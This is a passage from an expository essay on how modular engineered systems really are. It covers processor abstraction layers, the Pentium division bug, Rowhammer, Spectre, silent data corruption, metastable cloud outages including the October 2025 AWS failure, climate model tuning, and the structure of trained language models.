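| Physical reality | Simplified description | What keeps the description accurate |
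|---|---|---|
| Transistors with continuously varying voltages | Logic gates that output 0 or 1 | A gap between the voltages that count as 0 and as 1 |
| Gates whose outputs flicker before settling | Blocks, such as adders, that give one answer per clock tick | A clock slow enough for every signal to settle |
| Blocks working on many operations at once | A list of instructions that run one after another | Control circuits that deliver the results in program order |

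If a gate outputs at most 0.1 volts for a 0, and the next gate accepts anything up to 0.3 volts as a 0, interference of up to 0.2 volts has no effect. Because gates amplify, small disturbances also do not build up along a chain of gates.

The clock similarly keeps differences in timing from causing errors. When the inputs to an adder change, its output may flicker until the slowest signal arrives. Small stores called registers record the output only when the clock ticks, so the flicker does no harm if it ends in time. At 4 GHz, the ticks are 250 picoseconds apart. If the slowest path goes through 20 gates that take 10 picoseconds each, and the register needs another 20 picoseconds, the signal arrives with 30 picoseconds to spare. Software checks every path by adding up its delays, assuming slow transistors, a low voltage and an unfavourable temperature. Thompson had no such check for his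 circuit, because it had no clock.

The top layer is the instruction set, the list of operations that software can use, such as adding two numbers or loading a value from memory. It specifies the result of each instruction but generally not how long the instruction takes. Designers can therefore completely redesign the inside of a processor, and old programs will still run.

### The Pentium division error and formal verification

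Before a factory makes a chip, engineers describe the design in a specialised programming language, simulate it on test inputs and compare the results with the correct answers. They can try only a small sample of the possible inputs. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years.

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, showed what a sample can miss. It divided numbers by a version of long division that produces one base-4 digit of the answer at each step. Let *r* be the ratio of the current remainder to the divisor. The processor looks up a digit *q*, which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the ratio for the next step is

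*r*′ = 4(*r* − *q*)

The method works as long as *r* stays between −8/3 and 8/3. The digit does not have to be exact, because later digits can correct a small error. But five of the 2,048 entries in the lookup table contained 0 instead of 2. If *r* is 2.6, the correct digit gives a new ratio of 2.4, which is within range. A digit of 0 gives 10.4, which later digits cannot bring back into range.

According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), only about one in nine billion values caused Intel's Pentium processor to give a wrong answer. Intel discovered the problem in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design. In October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed errors in his work on prime numbers and traced them to the processor. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December, after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel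 agreed to replace all the flawed chips, at a cost of $475 million.

Intel attributed the five missing entries to an error in a script. The 2024 analysis of the chip under a microscope found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and attributed them to a mathematical mistake in defining the table. Either way, engineers could trace the fault to one table and correct it without redesigning the rest of the processor. The corrected table needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

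The episode encouraged chip makers to adopt formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. For the Pentium's method, an engineer would prove that *r* starts within the range and that no step can take it outside, which together cover every step of every division. Proving that no step can take *r* outside the range requires checking each of the table's 2,048 entries against all the values that can lead to it, so the work depends on the size of the table and not on the number of possible divisions. The five faulty entries would have failed this check.

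In the mid-1990s, researchers working with AMD used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify the division method of AMD's K5 processor. Intel later relied mainly on formal verification to check the execution units of the Core i7. Other tools prove that two versions of a circuit always give the same output, or search every state that a small controller can reach. A whole processor has far too many states to search, so engineers generally prove properties of individual blocks and rely on simulation for the rest.

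These proofs assume that gates perform their logical functions correctly and that the specification covers everything that matters. Rowhammer and silent data corruption violate the first assumption, and Spectre and Meltdown exploit behaviour that the specification leaves out.

### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows. Each row has a wire, called a wordline, whose voltage rises when the memory opens the row for reading or writing. The charge leaks away, so the memory must refresh every row, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. If a program makes the memory open and close one row many times, the changing voltage on the wordline makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, the bit it stores changes value.

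Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers. They produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most sensitive module produced an error after 139,000 accesses to a row. The memory could open a row about once every 50 nanoseconds, so this took about 7 milliseconds, well within the time between refreshes. In a control experiment, they read one address repeatedly while the row stayed open, and saw no errors. Therefore, opening and closing the row caused the errors, not reading from it.

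Reading memory should not change it, and writing should change only the chosen address. Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can alter data in neighbouring rows, violates both rules. Those rows can belong to different programs, so one program can alter another's data without permission. Mutlu and Kim describe it in *RowHammer* as perhaps the first circuit-level fault to cause a widespread security vulnerability.

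The path was a hidden coupling, since no description of the memory available to programmers included it. Manufacturers were less surprised, because they had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb one another. They had responded by insulating cells better and screening out bad chips, and Intel had filed patents on "row hammer" by 2012. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) notes that the physical mechanisms proposed in earlier work still do not explain all the errors that experimenters have measured. Researchers have also found that keeping a row open for a long time can corrupt neighbouring rows.

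#### Repairs that reduced the leak

Kim and colleagues proposed that whenever the memory opens a row, it should refresh each neighbouring row with a small probability *p*. The chance that a given neighbour goes *N* openings without a refresh is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* = 1/2,000 and *N* = 139,000, this is less than 10⁻³⁰. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that the number of openings needed to cause a failure has been falling over time. If it fell to 5,000, the chance with the same *p* would be about 8 per cent, and the memory would have to refresh neighbours much more often.

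Manufacturers instead widely adopted a defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, and attackers learned to overwhelm it. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that the trackers in newer DDR5 memory have considerably fewer blind spots than the older ones, but still have some. The researchers tested their attack on 15 modules, all from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the result as the first use of Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the error correction built into the chips did not prevent the attack.

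Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI, seemed safer until recently. The first successful attack on their memory produced about 16 errors per gigabyte, and the best one before *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 758. *GPUThor* reports between 72,000 and 377,000 errors per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction off. An earlier attack on ordinary DDR4 memory had reached 550,000.

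NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which can repair one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two wrong bits, which the code can detect but not correct, and two groups with three, which it can neither correct nor reliably detect. With error correction on, one GPU still had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one forced a reset. The researchers also gained control of the system, partly because the GPU keeps running briefly after it detects an error. Error correction repairs the great majority of the errors, but activity in one row of memory can still change bits in another.

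Setting a safe limit for each chip is also difficult. *DiscoRD* (2026) reports that measuring the sensitivity of every row takes a long time, and that applying a single measurement to all rows can leave errors undetected. Some newer defences count how often the memory opens each row and, when a count gets too high, pause normal work to refresh the neighbouring rows, which can delay other programs. *JENGA* (2026) examines how an attacker could exploit counter-based defences to disrupt systems that must respond on time. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies here, because the added protection gives programs another way to affect each other.

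### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown exploit two features that designers added to make processors faster, and they need no electrical disturbance. Several research groups discovered the attacks independently in 2017, and the attacks became public in January 2018.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from it may take a few nanoseconds, while reading from main memory takes around a hundred. In speculative execution, the processor predicts the outcome when a program reaches a decision, and works ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and continues down the correct path.

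Suppose a program checks that a requested position is within a list before reading it. The processor may wrongly predict that the check will succeed, read a secret stored beyond the end of the list, and use it to decide which piece of memory to load next. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results, but the loaded memory stays in the cache. By timing certain reads, another program can work out which piece was loaded and infer the secret from that. *dfence* (2026) describes this variant along with others that exploit different predictions.

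Meltdown used a related weakness. On affected processors, an ordinary program could start working with data from the operating system's protected memory before the processor finished checking whether the program had permission. The processor eventually blocked the access, but traces of the data remained in the cache.

In both cases the instructions gave the results that the instruction set specification required. A formal proof that a processor met this specification would not have revealed the leak, because the specification did not cover timing or the contents of the cache, which is the kind of gap in requirements that Leveson describes.

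Programs shared a cache by design, and cryptographers had extracted secret keys from cache timing more than a decade earlier. Almost everyone had missed that the work discarded in speculative execution could expose another program's secrets to these methods. Intel had sold processors with speculative execution since 1995, so this risk went unrecognised for over twenty years.

Engineers fixed Meltdown fairly completely. Operating systems removed almost all of their protected memory from the addresses a running program could reach, and newer processors prevent speculative work from using data without permission. These changes restored the separation that Meltdown had broken, but researchers soon found related attacks.

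Spectre has been harder to repair because processors get much of their speed from prediction. Intel and AMD proposed placing barrier instructions near vulnerable decisions to make the processor wait. *PerSpectron* (2026) points out that this removes the speed gained from speculation at those points, and *dfence* suggests more selective barriers to reduce the slowdown. Other proposals divide the cache between programs or hide the effects of speculative work until the processor confirms its prediction. *CCX* (2026), a study of protected computing environments, observes that most modern hardware countermeasures against such leaks have proved insufficient over time. The repairs for Spectre have closed some routes and slowed others, but programs still share the hardware that makes the leaks possible.

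### Silent data corruption

Some processors calculate wrongly. In 2021, Google and Facebook reported that a small number of their machines gave incorrect results without crashing or raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google project to find such machines, distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip of a design, from electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips. The Pentium had a logic bug, but silent corruption in data centres seems to come mainly from electrical defects. Unlike the passing particle strikes that can upset avionics, these defects can make the same chip fail repeatedly.

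Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. A core is a unit of a processor that can run its own program. They noted that most software relies on a core either working or visibly stopping, an assumption they called a fiction. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced the loss of files from a database at Facebook to one core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software took this result as a file size and skipped the file because it appeared to be empty.

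Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays and similar causes. Whether a faulty device produces an error can depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the age of the chip.

#### Why testing one instruction at a time fails

Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, tested over 3,000 Google servers that earlier checks had flagged as suspect or defective. Their method runs an instruction twice in the same program with the same inputs and compares the answers. Even with identical inputs, the worst defects often do not give the same wrong answer both times.

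In one simulation, a small processor had a control signal stuck on. The signal indicated that a number was ready for the next instruction, whether or not it had arrived. When the processor carried out two identical multiplications in a row, the first used a zero because the real number had not yet arrived. The number had arrived by the second multiplication, which gave the correct answer. The error depended on what the rest of the processor was doing at the time.

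The new checks found 39 per cent more defective servers than the standard checks in the same programs. The researchers then tried to reproduce errors by running single instructions for 100 hours, using the inputs that had failed before. This reproduced errors on only one of the servers they analysed. Another needed a short sequence of instructions, and the rest showed errors only in longer programs. Among 93 defective servers, 44 per cent made errors in more than one type of instruction, so knowing which instruction failed did not reliably identify the faulty circuit.

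These servers were selected because other tests had suggested they were faulty, so the percentages may not apply to defective chips in general. But testing instructions separately clearly failed here. An instruction can pass every test on its own and still fail in a program, because a defect lets the state of the surrounding circuits affect its result.

#### Faults in AI training clusters

These faults matter more when training a large AI model, because thousands of chips repeatedly combine their results. At one defective device per thousand, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 100. Google's *Gemini* (2023) report said that silent corruption was likely to affect training every week or two. Meta had six such incidents in a 54-day training run, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

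In a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent of the total. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive values out of a model's two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

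ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published the most detailed evidence on GPUs. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard tests missed over 60 per cent of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared around a year afterwards. When the team reran the work that had first exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million attempts. Detailed monitoring reduced the error rate on two GPUs, much as connecting test equipment to Thompson's circuit sometimes changed its behaviour.

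Zheng and colleagues solved much of the problem by making training repeatable. They fix the order of every calculation, so two groups of healthy GPUs given the same data must produce results that are identical to the last bit. If the results differ, engineers trace the fault to a group and then to a device. The system has handled 40 incidents and reduced diagnosis time from days to under an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar method that Google uses for its own chips.

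Engineers remove a faulty GPU and continue training on others instead of repairing the defective circuit, often without learning which transistor failed or how. The GPU can be replaced as a unit even when the circuits inside it no longer behave as separate parts, so this restores a working system, though it does not prevent other GPUs from developing faults.

### Whether the layers or the margins keep parts separate

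Chips are arguably the strongest example of modular engineering because their layers let engineers do things they could hardly do otherwise. Programmers can write for a processor without knowing where its transistors are, and mathematicians can prove that a divider is correct without considering the rest of the chip. Billions of chips work this way every day, and the failures described here are rare or take deliberate effort to provoke.

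On another view, the parts of a chip interact strongly all the time, and designers keep this from mattering by leaving enough room between cells, between voltages and between clock ticks. If separation depends on these physical margins, cells should disturb one another more easily when manufacturers make them smaller, unless designers add new protection, whereas if the logical layers were enough to separate the parts, smaller cells would be just as independent as larger ones.

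The history of Rowhammer supports the second prediction. Every module from 2012 and 2013 that Kim and colleagues tested was vulnerable, while some older ones were not, and *JENGA* attributes the worsening problem to smaller cells that hold less charge. The chips are still modular, but to keep them that way manufacturers have to keep using extra space and power and giving up some speed. In Simon's terms, the chip remains nearly decomposable, although a weak disturbance repeated often enough can still flip a bit.

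In Spectre, every circuit worked as intended but the interface was incomplete, so wider electrical margins would not have stopped it. Some researchers have therefore proposed hardware-software contracts, which would specify what a processor may reveal through timing as well as what each instruction must calculate. Engineers could then try to prove that a design leaks nothing else. In return, chip makers could no longer change a processor's timing however they liked, even if its answers stayed the same.

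## Large software systems: cloud services and climate models

Files of program code do not physically interfere with each other, as memory cells can when charge leaks between them. Software engineers can also read every line of a program and test perfect copies of it. These advantages should make software the easiest kind of large system to divide into parts and to predict.

Large programs still behave in ways their engineers don't expect. Researchers have studied this problem closely in cloud services, which run other companies' websites and databases, and in the models scientists use to project the climate. In this section, "part" means a source file in written code, a service in a running cloud system, and a module, such as the ocean or the atmosphere, in a climate model.

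### Measuring how tightly programs are connected

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) compared the Linux operating system with Mozilla, a web browser that Netscape had developed commercially before publishing its code in 1998. They measured propagation cost, the share of a program's files that an average change can reach. This share tends to vary with program size, so they chose versions with about 1,700 files each.

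| Program | Propagation cost | Files that an average change can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, early 1998 | About 17% | About 290 |
| Linux, version of similar size | About 5% | About 90 |
| Mozilla, after a redesign later in 1998 | Under 3% | About 40 |

The difference in modularity between Mozilla and Linux is hard to interpret because a browser and an operating system do different jobs, and different kinds of organisation wrote these two. Mozilla's redesign is better evidence because it changed a single program. Its developers set out to make it more modular, and the result was more modular than Linux, so the browser's job had not required the earlier, less modular structure. The published version of *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* calls its results exploratory.

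A lower propagation cost is useful only if it makes a program easier to maintain. An MIT thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, studied eight versions of one firm's product and found that differences in complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity and a threefold increase in defect density.

In *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment*, Cai, He and colleagues (2025) studied 1,252 active projects at Google, each with at least 500 files. For each project, they calculated how much of the code written for new features or bug fixes went to features. Projects with a higher propagation cost had a lower share. They estimated that an increase in propagation cost equal to a tenth of the sample's range was associated with a fall of about 13 percentage points in that share. This slope cannot continue across the whole range,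 because the share would drop below zero.

Neither the number of files nor the number of lines was significantly related to this share, which suggests that tangled code is a bigger burden than a large amount of code. But Cai and colleagues did not follow projects over time or control for their age. An old program may have tangled code and also need few new features, so age alone could produce the correlation. Decoupling level, an alternative measure of modularity, also had no significant relation to the share.

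Propagation cost describes a program's code, but not what happens when thousands of running copies compete for the same machines.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

When one program sends another a request and gets no answer within a set time, it usually tries again. Retrying is sensible if the network lost the message, but if the other program is overloaded, it makes the overload worse.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work on the same machines cuts its capacity to 600, and a queue forms. Soon every request waits longer than its sender's time limit. Each sender gives up and retries once, while the service uses its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The last two rows of the table extend the example to show how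 operators could end the overload.

| Stage | New requests per second | Retries | Total load | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 700 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Interference begins | 700 | 0 | 700 | 600 |
| Senders start to retry | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Interference ends | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Operators turn away some new requests | 450 | 450 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Queue clears and retries stop | 450 | 0 | 450 | 1,000 |

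After the interference ends, the service has its full capacity back but would stay overloaded indefinitely if operators did nothing. Once the queue has cleared, they can admit all 700 requests again without trouble.

If *L* new requests arrive each second and senders repeat each failed request *r* times, the load during an overload approaches (1 + *r*)*L*. A service with capacity *C* can therefore get stuck whenever

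(1 + *r*)*L* > *C*

With one retry and a capacity of 1,000, the threshold is 500 new requests a second. Below 500, the service recovers by itself from any temporary overload. Between 500 and 1,000, it runs normally until a disturbance overloads it, and then it may not recover by itself.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. They called a service vulnerable when it works normally but could get stuck, and they observed that operators deliberately run services this way because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers nine out of ten. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, which then responds too slowly to refill the cache. Bronson and colleagues treated the feedback that sustains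 an overload as its root cause, because many different events could have started it.

Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well. Brooker also pointed out that retries reduce the errors users see on ordinary days while making the service more vulnerable. A team that judges its work by the daily error rate will therefore see retries as an improvement.

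Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers, and operators usually had to turn away work to recover. Many of the reports were vague, so the researchers relied on judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. Companies seldom publish reports on minor incidents, so the survey cannot show how often services get stuck briefly.

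Testing the parts separately would not reveal the danger, which comes from combining them at a particular load. On their own, retries help a client cope with lost messages, and a queue helps a server cope with short bursts. Testing the whole service is difficult too. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) argues that the range of possible loads, time limits and settings is too large to search by testing unless engineers first narrow it down, and proposes using queueing theory and simulators to do so. Isaacs and colleagues presented the idea in May 2025, five months before a service at AWS got stuck in this way.

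### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS rents out computers and software from groups of data centres that it calls Regions. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, many services in its Northern Virginia Region began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans from different locations. AWS runs three so that updates can continue if one fails.

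That night, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and began updating the directory. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. A finally reached the entry for DynamoDB and replaced B's plan with its own, much older one. Its check was now out of date, but it did not check again.
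4. B started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted A's plan, which was now in use.

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the Region. It also left the records inconsistent, so no Enactor could apply a new plan and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Either of two small changes would have prevented the empty record. A could have repeated its check at the moment of writing, or B could have been blocked from deleting a plan in use. The race was also a side effect of running more than one Enactor as a safety measure. A single Enactor, working through one plan at a time, could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one.

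#### Services that depended on the database

Without DynamoDB, customers could not start new virtual machines, and many could not sign in to AWS. People who phoned companies using Amazon's call-centre software heard busy tones or silence. Amazon reported that the outage also affected its own shop.

Some of the dependencies were hidden. Redshift, a service for analysing data, looked up some of its users through a system in Northern Virginia even when the customer was in another Region, so those users could not log in anywhere in the world. AWS's customer support site switched to another Region as designed, but it relied on a system for account information that its designers had expected to fail only by not responding. When that system returned invalid responses instead, the site locked out legitimate customers. Google's engineers had criticised the similar assumption that a processor core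 either works or visibly stops.

#### Why recovery took so long

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, but new virtual machines still fail to start |
| 4:14 am | Engineers restrict incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages the physical servers |
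| 5:28 am | That system recovers, and some new virtual machines start |
| 6:21 am | A backlog delays network settings for new machines |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy capacity |
| 10:36 am | Network settings arrive on time again |
| 1:50 pm | Engineers finish lifting the restrictions on new virtual machines |
| 2:20 pm | The last of the main disruptions ends |

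The longest delay started with a system that manages the physical servers. It holds a temporary lease on each server and uses the DynamoDB database to renew it every few minutes. A server without a lease cannot take new virtual machines. Leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable, and when it came back, the system tried to renew them across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

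AWS calls this congestive collapse. It also fits Bronson's definition of a metastable failure, because the overload lasted for almost two hours after its trigger had gone and ended only when engineers cut the incoming work. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several remedies before one worked.

Clearing this jam led to others. Virtual machines began to start again, but so many were waiting that their network settings arrived late. An automatic health check tested some of the machines too early and found them faulty. It took working equipment out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which triggered another safeguard that removed still more capacity. Engineers ended the cycle by switching that safeguard off. The episode illustrates Perrow's point that safety devices can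 interact with the rest of a system.

AWS could fix the race condition in one place, but there was no single fault to fix for the slow recovery. It planned to limit how much capacity the safeguard can remove, restrict incoming work when queues grow, and add tests of the lease system's recovery. It also switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. The failure stayed within one Region, with a few exceptions such as the Redshift logins, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other Regions could still use them.

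### Errors that cancel in climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Separate modules represent the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and sea ice. Clouds are usually much smaller than a cell, so modellers estimate their average effect with simplified formulas. The formulas contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, and modellers adjust these until the whole model resembles the observed climate, a process called tuning.

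The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that tuning and patching gradually erode a climate model's modularity. When a team adds a module, it adjusts the module and its neighbours until the combination works. Each module then contains corrections for errors in the others, and after decades of this, no one can trace an error in the whole model to a single module. They thought it extremely difficult or even impossible to understand such a model by analysing its parts. They also expected different models to keep giving different forecasts.

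A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's clouds reflect 3 watts per square metre too much sunlight, and its sea ice reflects 3 watts too little. The total is right. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two errors, tuning the model to match the total ensures only that

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≈ 0

Any pair of opposite errors satisfies this, so the match doesn't show how large either error is. If a team replaces the cloud module with a perfect one, the model's total error grows by 3 watts. The errors may also stop cancelling in a warmer climate with less ice.

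Scientists regularly run many climate models under the same conditions and compare results such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In the sixth round, this ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C across the models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also drew on other evidence and judged in 2021 that the true value was very likely between 2 and 5 °C, so some of the newest models seemed to be wrong. *Fixing High ECS Models* (2022) uses these models to re-examine Lenhard and Winsberg's claim.

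The wide range fits their expectation of lasting disagreement, but it does not show that errors are untraceable, because scientists could disagree about clouds even if every module were completely separate. Attempts to diagnose errors in a particular model provide stronger evidence.

One of the models above the IPCC's range was CESM2, developed in the United States, with a sensitivity of more than 5 °C. Jiang Zhu and colleagues (2022) ran it under the conditions of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and it simulated a climate much colder than the geological evidence indicates. They then swapped older and newer versions of its cloud formulas and traced the excess cooling to the new ones. The code contained an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in clouds. Removing the limit and calculating cloud processes in shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cooling and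 reduced the sensitivity to about 4 °C.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, emphasises that scientists often succeed in diagnosing errors even though the models and the comparisons have become more complex. This may mean they have a working knowledge of their models' behaviour that they have never fully written down. O'Loughlin recommends that scientists state in advance which errors they expect, and keep a shared catalogue of past errors to guide later searches.

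The work on CESM2 suggests that "impossible" is too strong. The model's cloud formulas were still separate enough for scientists to swap them and learn something from the result. But the work also supports part of Lenhard and Winsberg's argument. The repaired model reproduced twentieth-century warming well and the original did so reasonably well, so scientists could not have used that record to tell which version was wrong. They needed evidence from a very different climate to find the error.

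### Why reading every line is not enough

Engineers could read all the code involved in the AWS race, and the fault was visible in it. But code shows what each process will do next, not the order in which several processes will act. Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such processes in about 5.6 trillion. Nearly all of these orders may be harmless. The AWS failure required a long delay in one Enactor just as another was about to clean up.

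Software can search such orders systematically if engineers first write a simplified description of the design. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how this method found a fault in DynamoDB that could have lost data. The fault had escaped extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps. The method covers only what engineers put into the description, so it could not have revealed the race if the description had assumed that the check at the start of an update would stay valid.

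Reading the code is not enough to predict a metastable failure, because whether the service in the earlier example gets stuck also depends on how many people are using it. Climate models present another difficulty. Their code gives the rules for each cell, but nobody can work out what those rules will produce over a simulated century without running the program. If the result is wrong, any of thousands of approximations could be responsible.

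### Fault injection and staged release

Since analysis misses so much, some companies cause failures on purpose. Around 2010, Netflix introduced a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix described the wider method in *Chaos Engineering* (2016). Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos customers start each second. They predict that it will stay steady through a particular fault, cause the fault for a small share of users, and compare those users with an unaffected group. If the measure drops, they stop the experiment and look for the weakness.

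The method can expose hidden dependencies because engineers can see a dependency's effects without knowing it exists. But a small or short test can miss failures that depend on scale or duration. The AWS lease system got stuck because leases had been expiring across a large fleet for more than two and a half hours. A test that cut off the database for a few minutes, or for a few servers, might have ended with a smooth recovery and given engineers false confidence.

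Engineers apply similar caution to new software through staged release. They send a small share of requests to the new version, compare its errors with the old version's, and increase its share gradually. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second and sends 1 per cent of them to a new version that fails once in every 100,000 requests. In an hour, the new version handles 360,000 requests and fails 3.6 times on average, so the chance of seeing no failure is e^(−3.6), or about 3 per cent.

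On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped these stages and sent an update to Windows computers around the world at once, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. By the company's account, the update made a program look up a 21st input value when it had only 20. Earlier tests had allowed any value in the 21st position, so they had never made the program read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company has since released such updates in stages.

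A small first stage works best for catching faults that appear quickly and affect each machine separately. It is less useful for catching overload, because a version with too many retries adds little to the total load while it handles only 1 per cent of requests. It would probably not have caught the AWS race either, since the address automation failed only after an unusual delay at the wrong moment.

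## Inside a trained neural network

Engineers wrote every line of the software behind the AWS outage, and someone could have explained what each line was for. A language model, the kind of neural network that chatbots use, also runs on code that people wrote, but that code is short and only specifies how to combine numbers. The model's behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, which a training program sets. Unlike Thompson and Layzell with their evolved circuit, researchers who have the weights can copy the model exactly and measure any signal inside it without disturbing it, but they still have to find out what its parts are.

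### What people design and what training sets

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small language model of typical design to study its inner workings. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 50,277. For each token in a passage, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, which it updates in four layers. Each layer first uses six attention heads to bring in information from earlier tokens. Then 3,072 neurons process each token's list separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, applies a simple function to it, and adds multiples of the result back to the list. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token that might come next.

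The researchers also chose the training text and the objective, which was to give a high probability to the token that came next. The training program, rather than the researchers, set the model's 67 million weights. It started from random weights, compared the model's predictions with real text, and repeatedly adjusted the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Like Thompson's search, it scored only the output, so nothing in the scoring directly favoured a tidy division of the work.

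Layers affect one another only through the lists of 768 numbers, which act as an interface, but every head and neuron can read a whole list and add to any part of it. If the neurons are the parts and hardly any weights are zero, a neuron in the first layer can affect every neuron in the three later layers. The propagation cost is then about 38 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the early version of Mozilla, and it approaches 50 per cent in a model with many layers. It cannot exceed 50 per cent because signals never return to an earlier layer while the model computes one prediction. This also rules out feedback loops like those in Thompson's circuit. The propagation cost shows that the designers imposed no modules within or across layers, but training might still produce some, because the measure ignores the strength of connections.

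### Neurons, heads and features

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, because the design defines them and researchers can switch each one off. Some have a clear function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in image classifiers that detect curves. It also reports that neurons in language models rarely match one clean property of the text, and many respond to several unrelated things. Altering such a neuron to correct one behaviour would probably disturb others.

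Attention heads have a similar problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues split their model's attention weights into pieces with recognisable functions, most of the pieces were spread across several heads.

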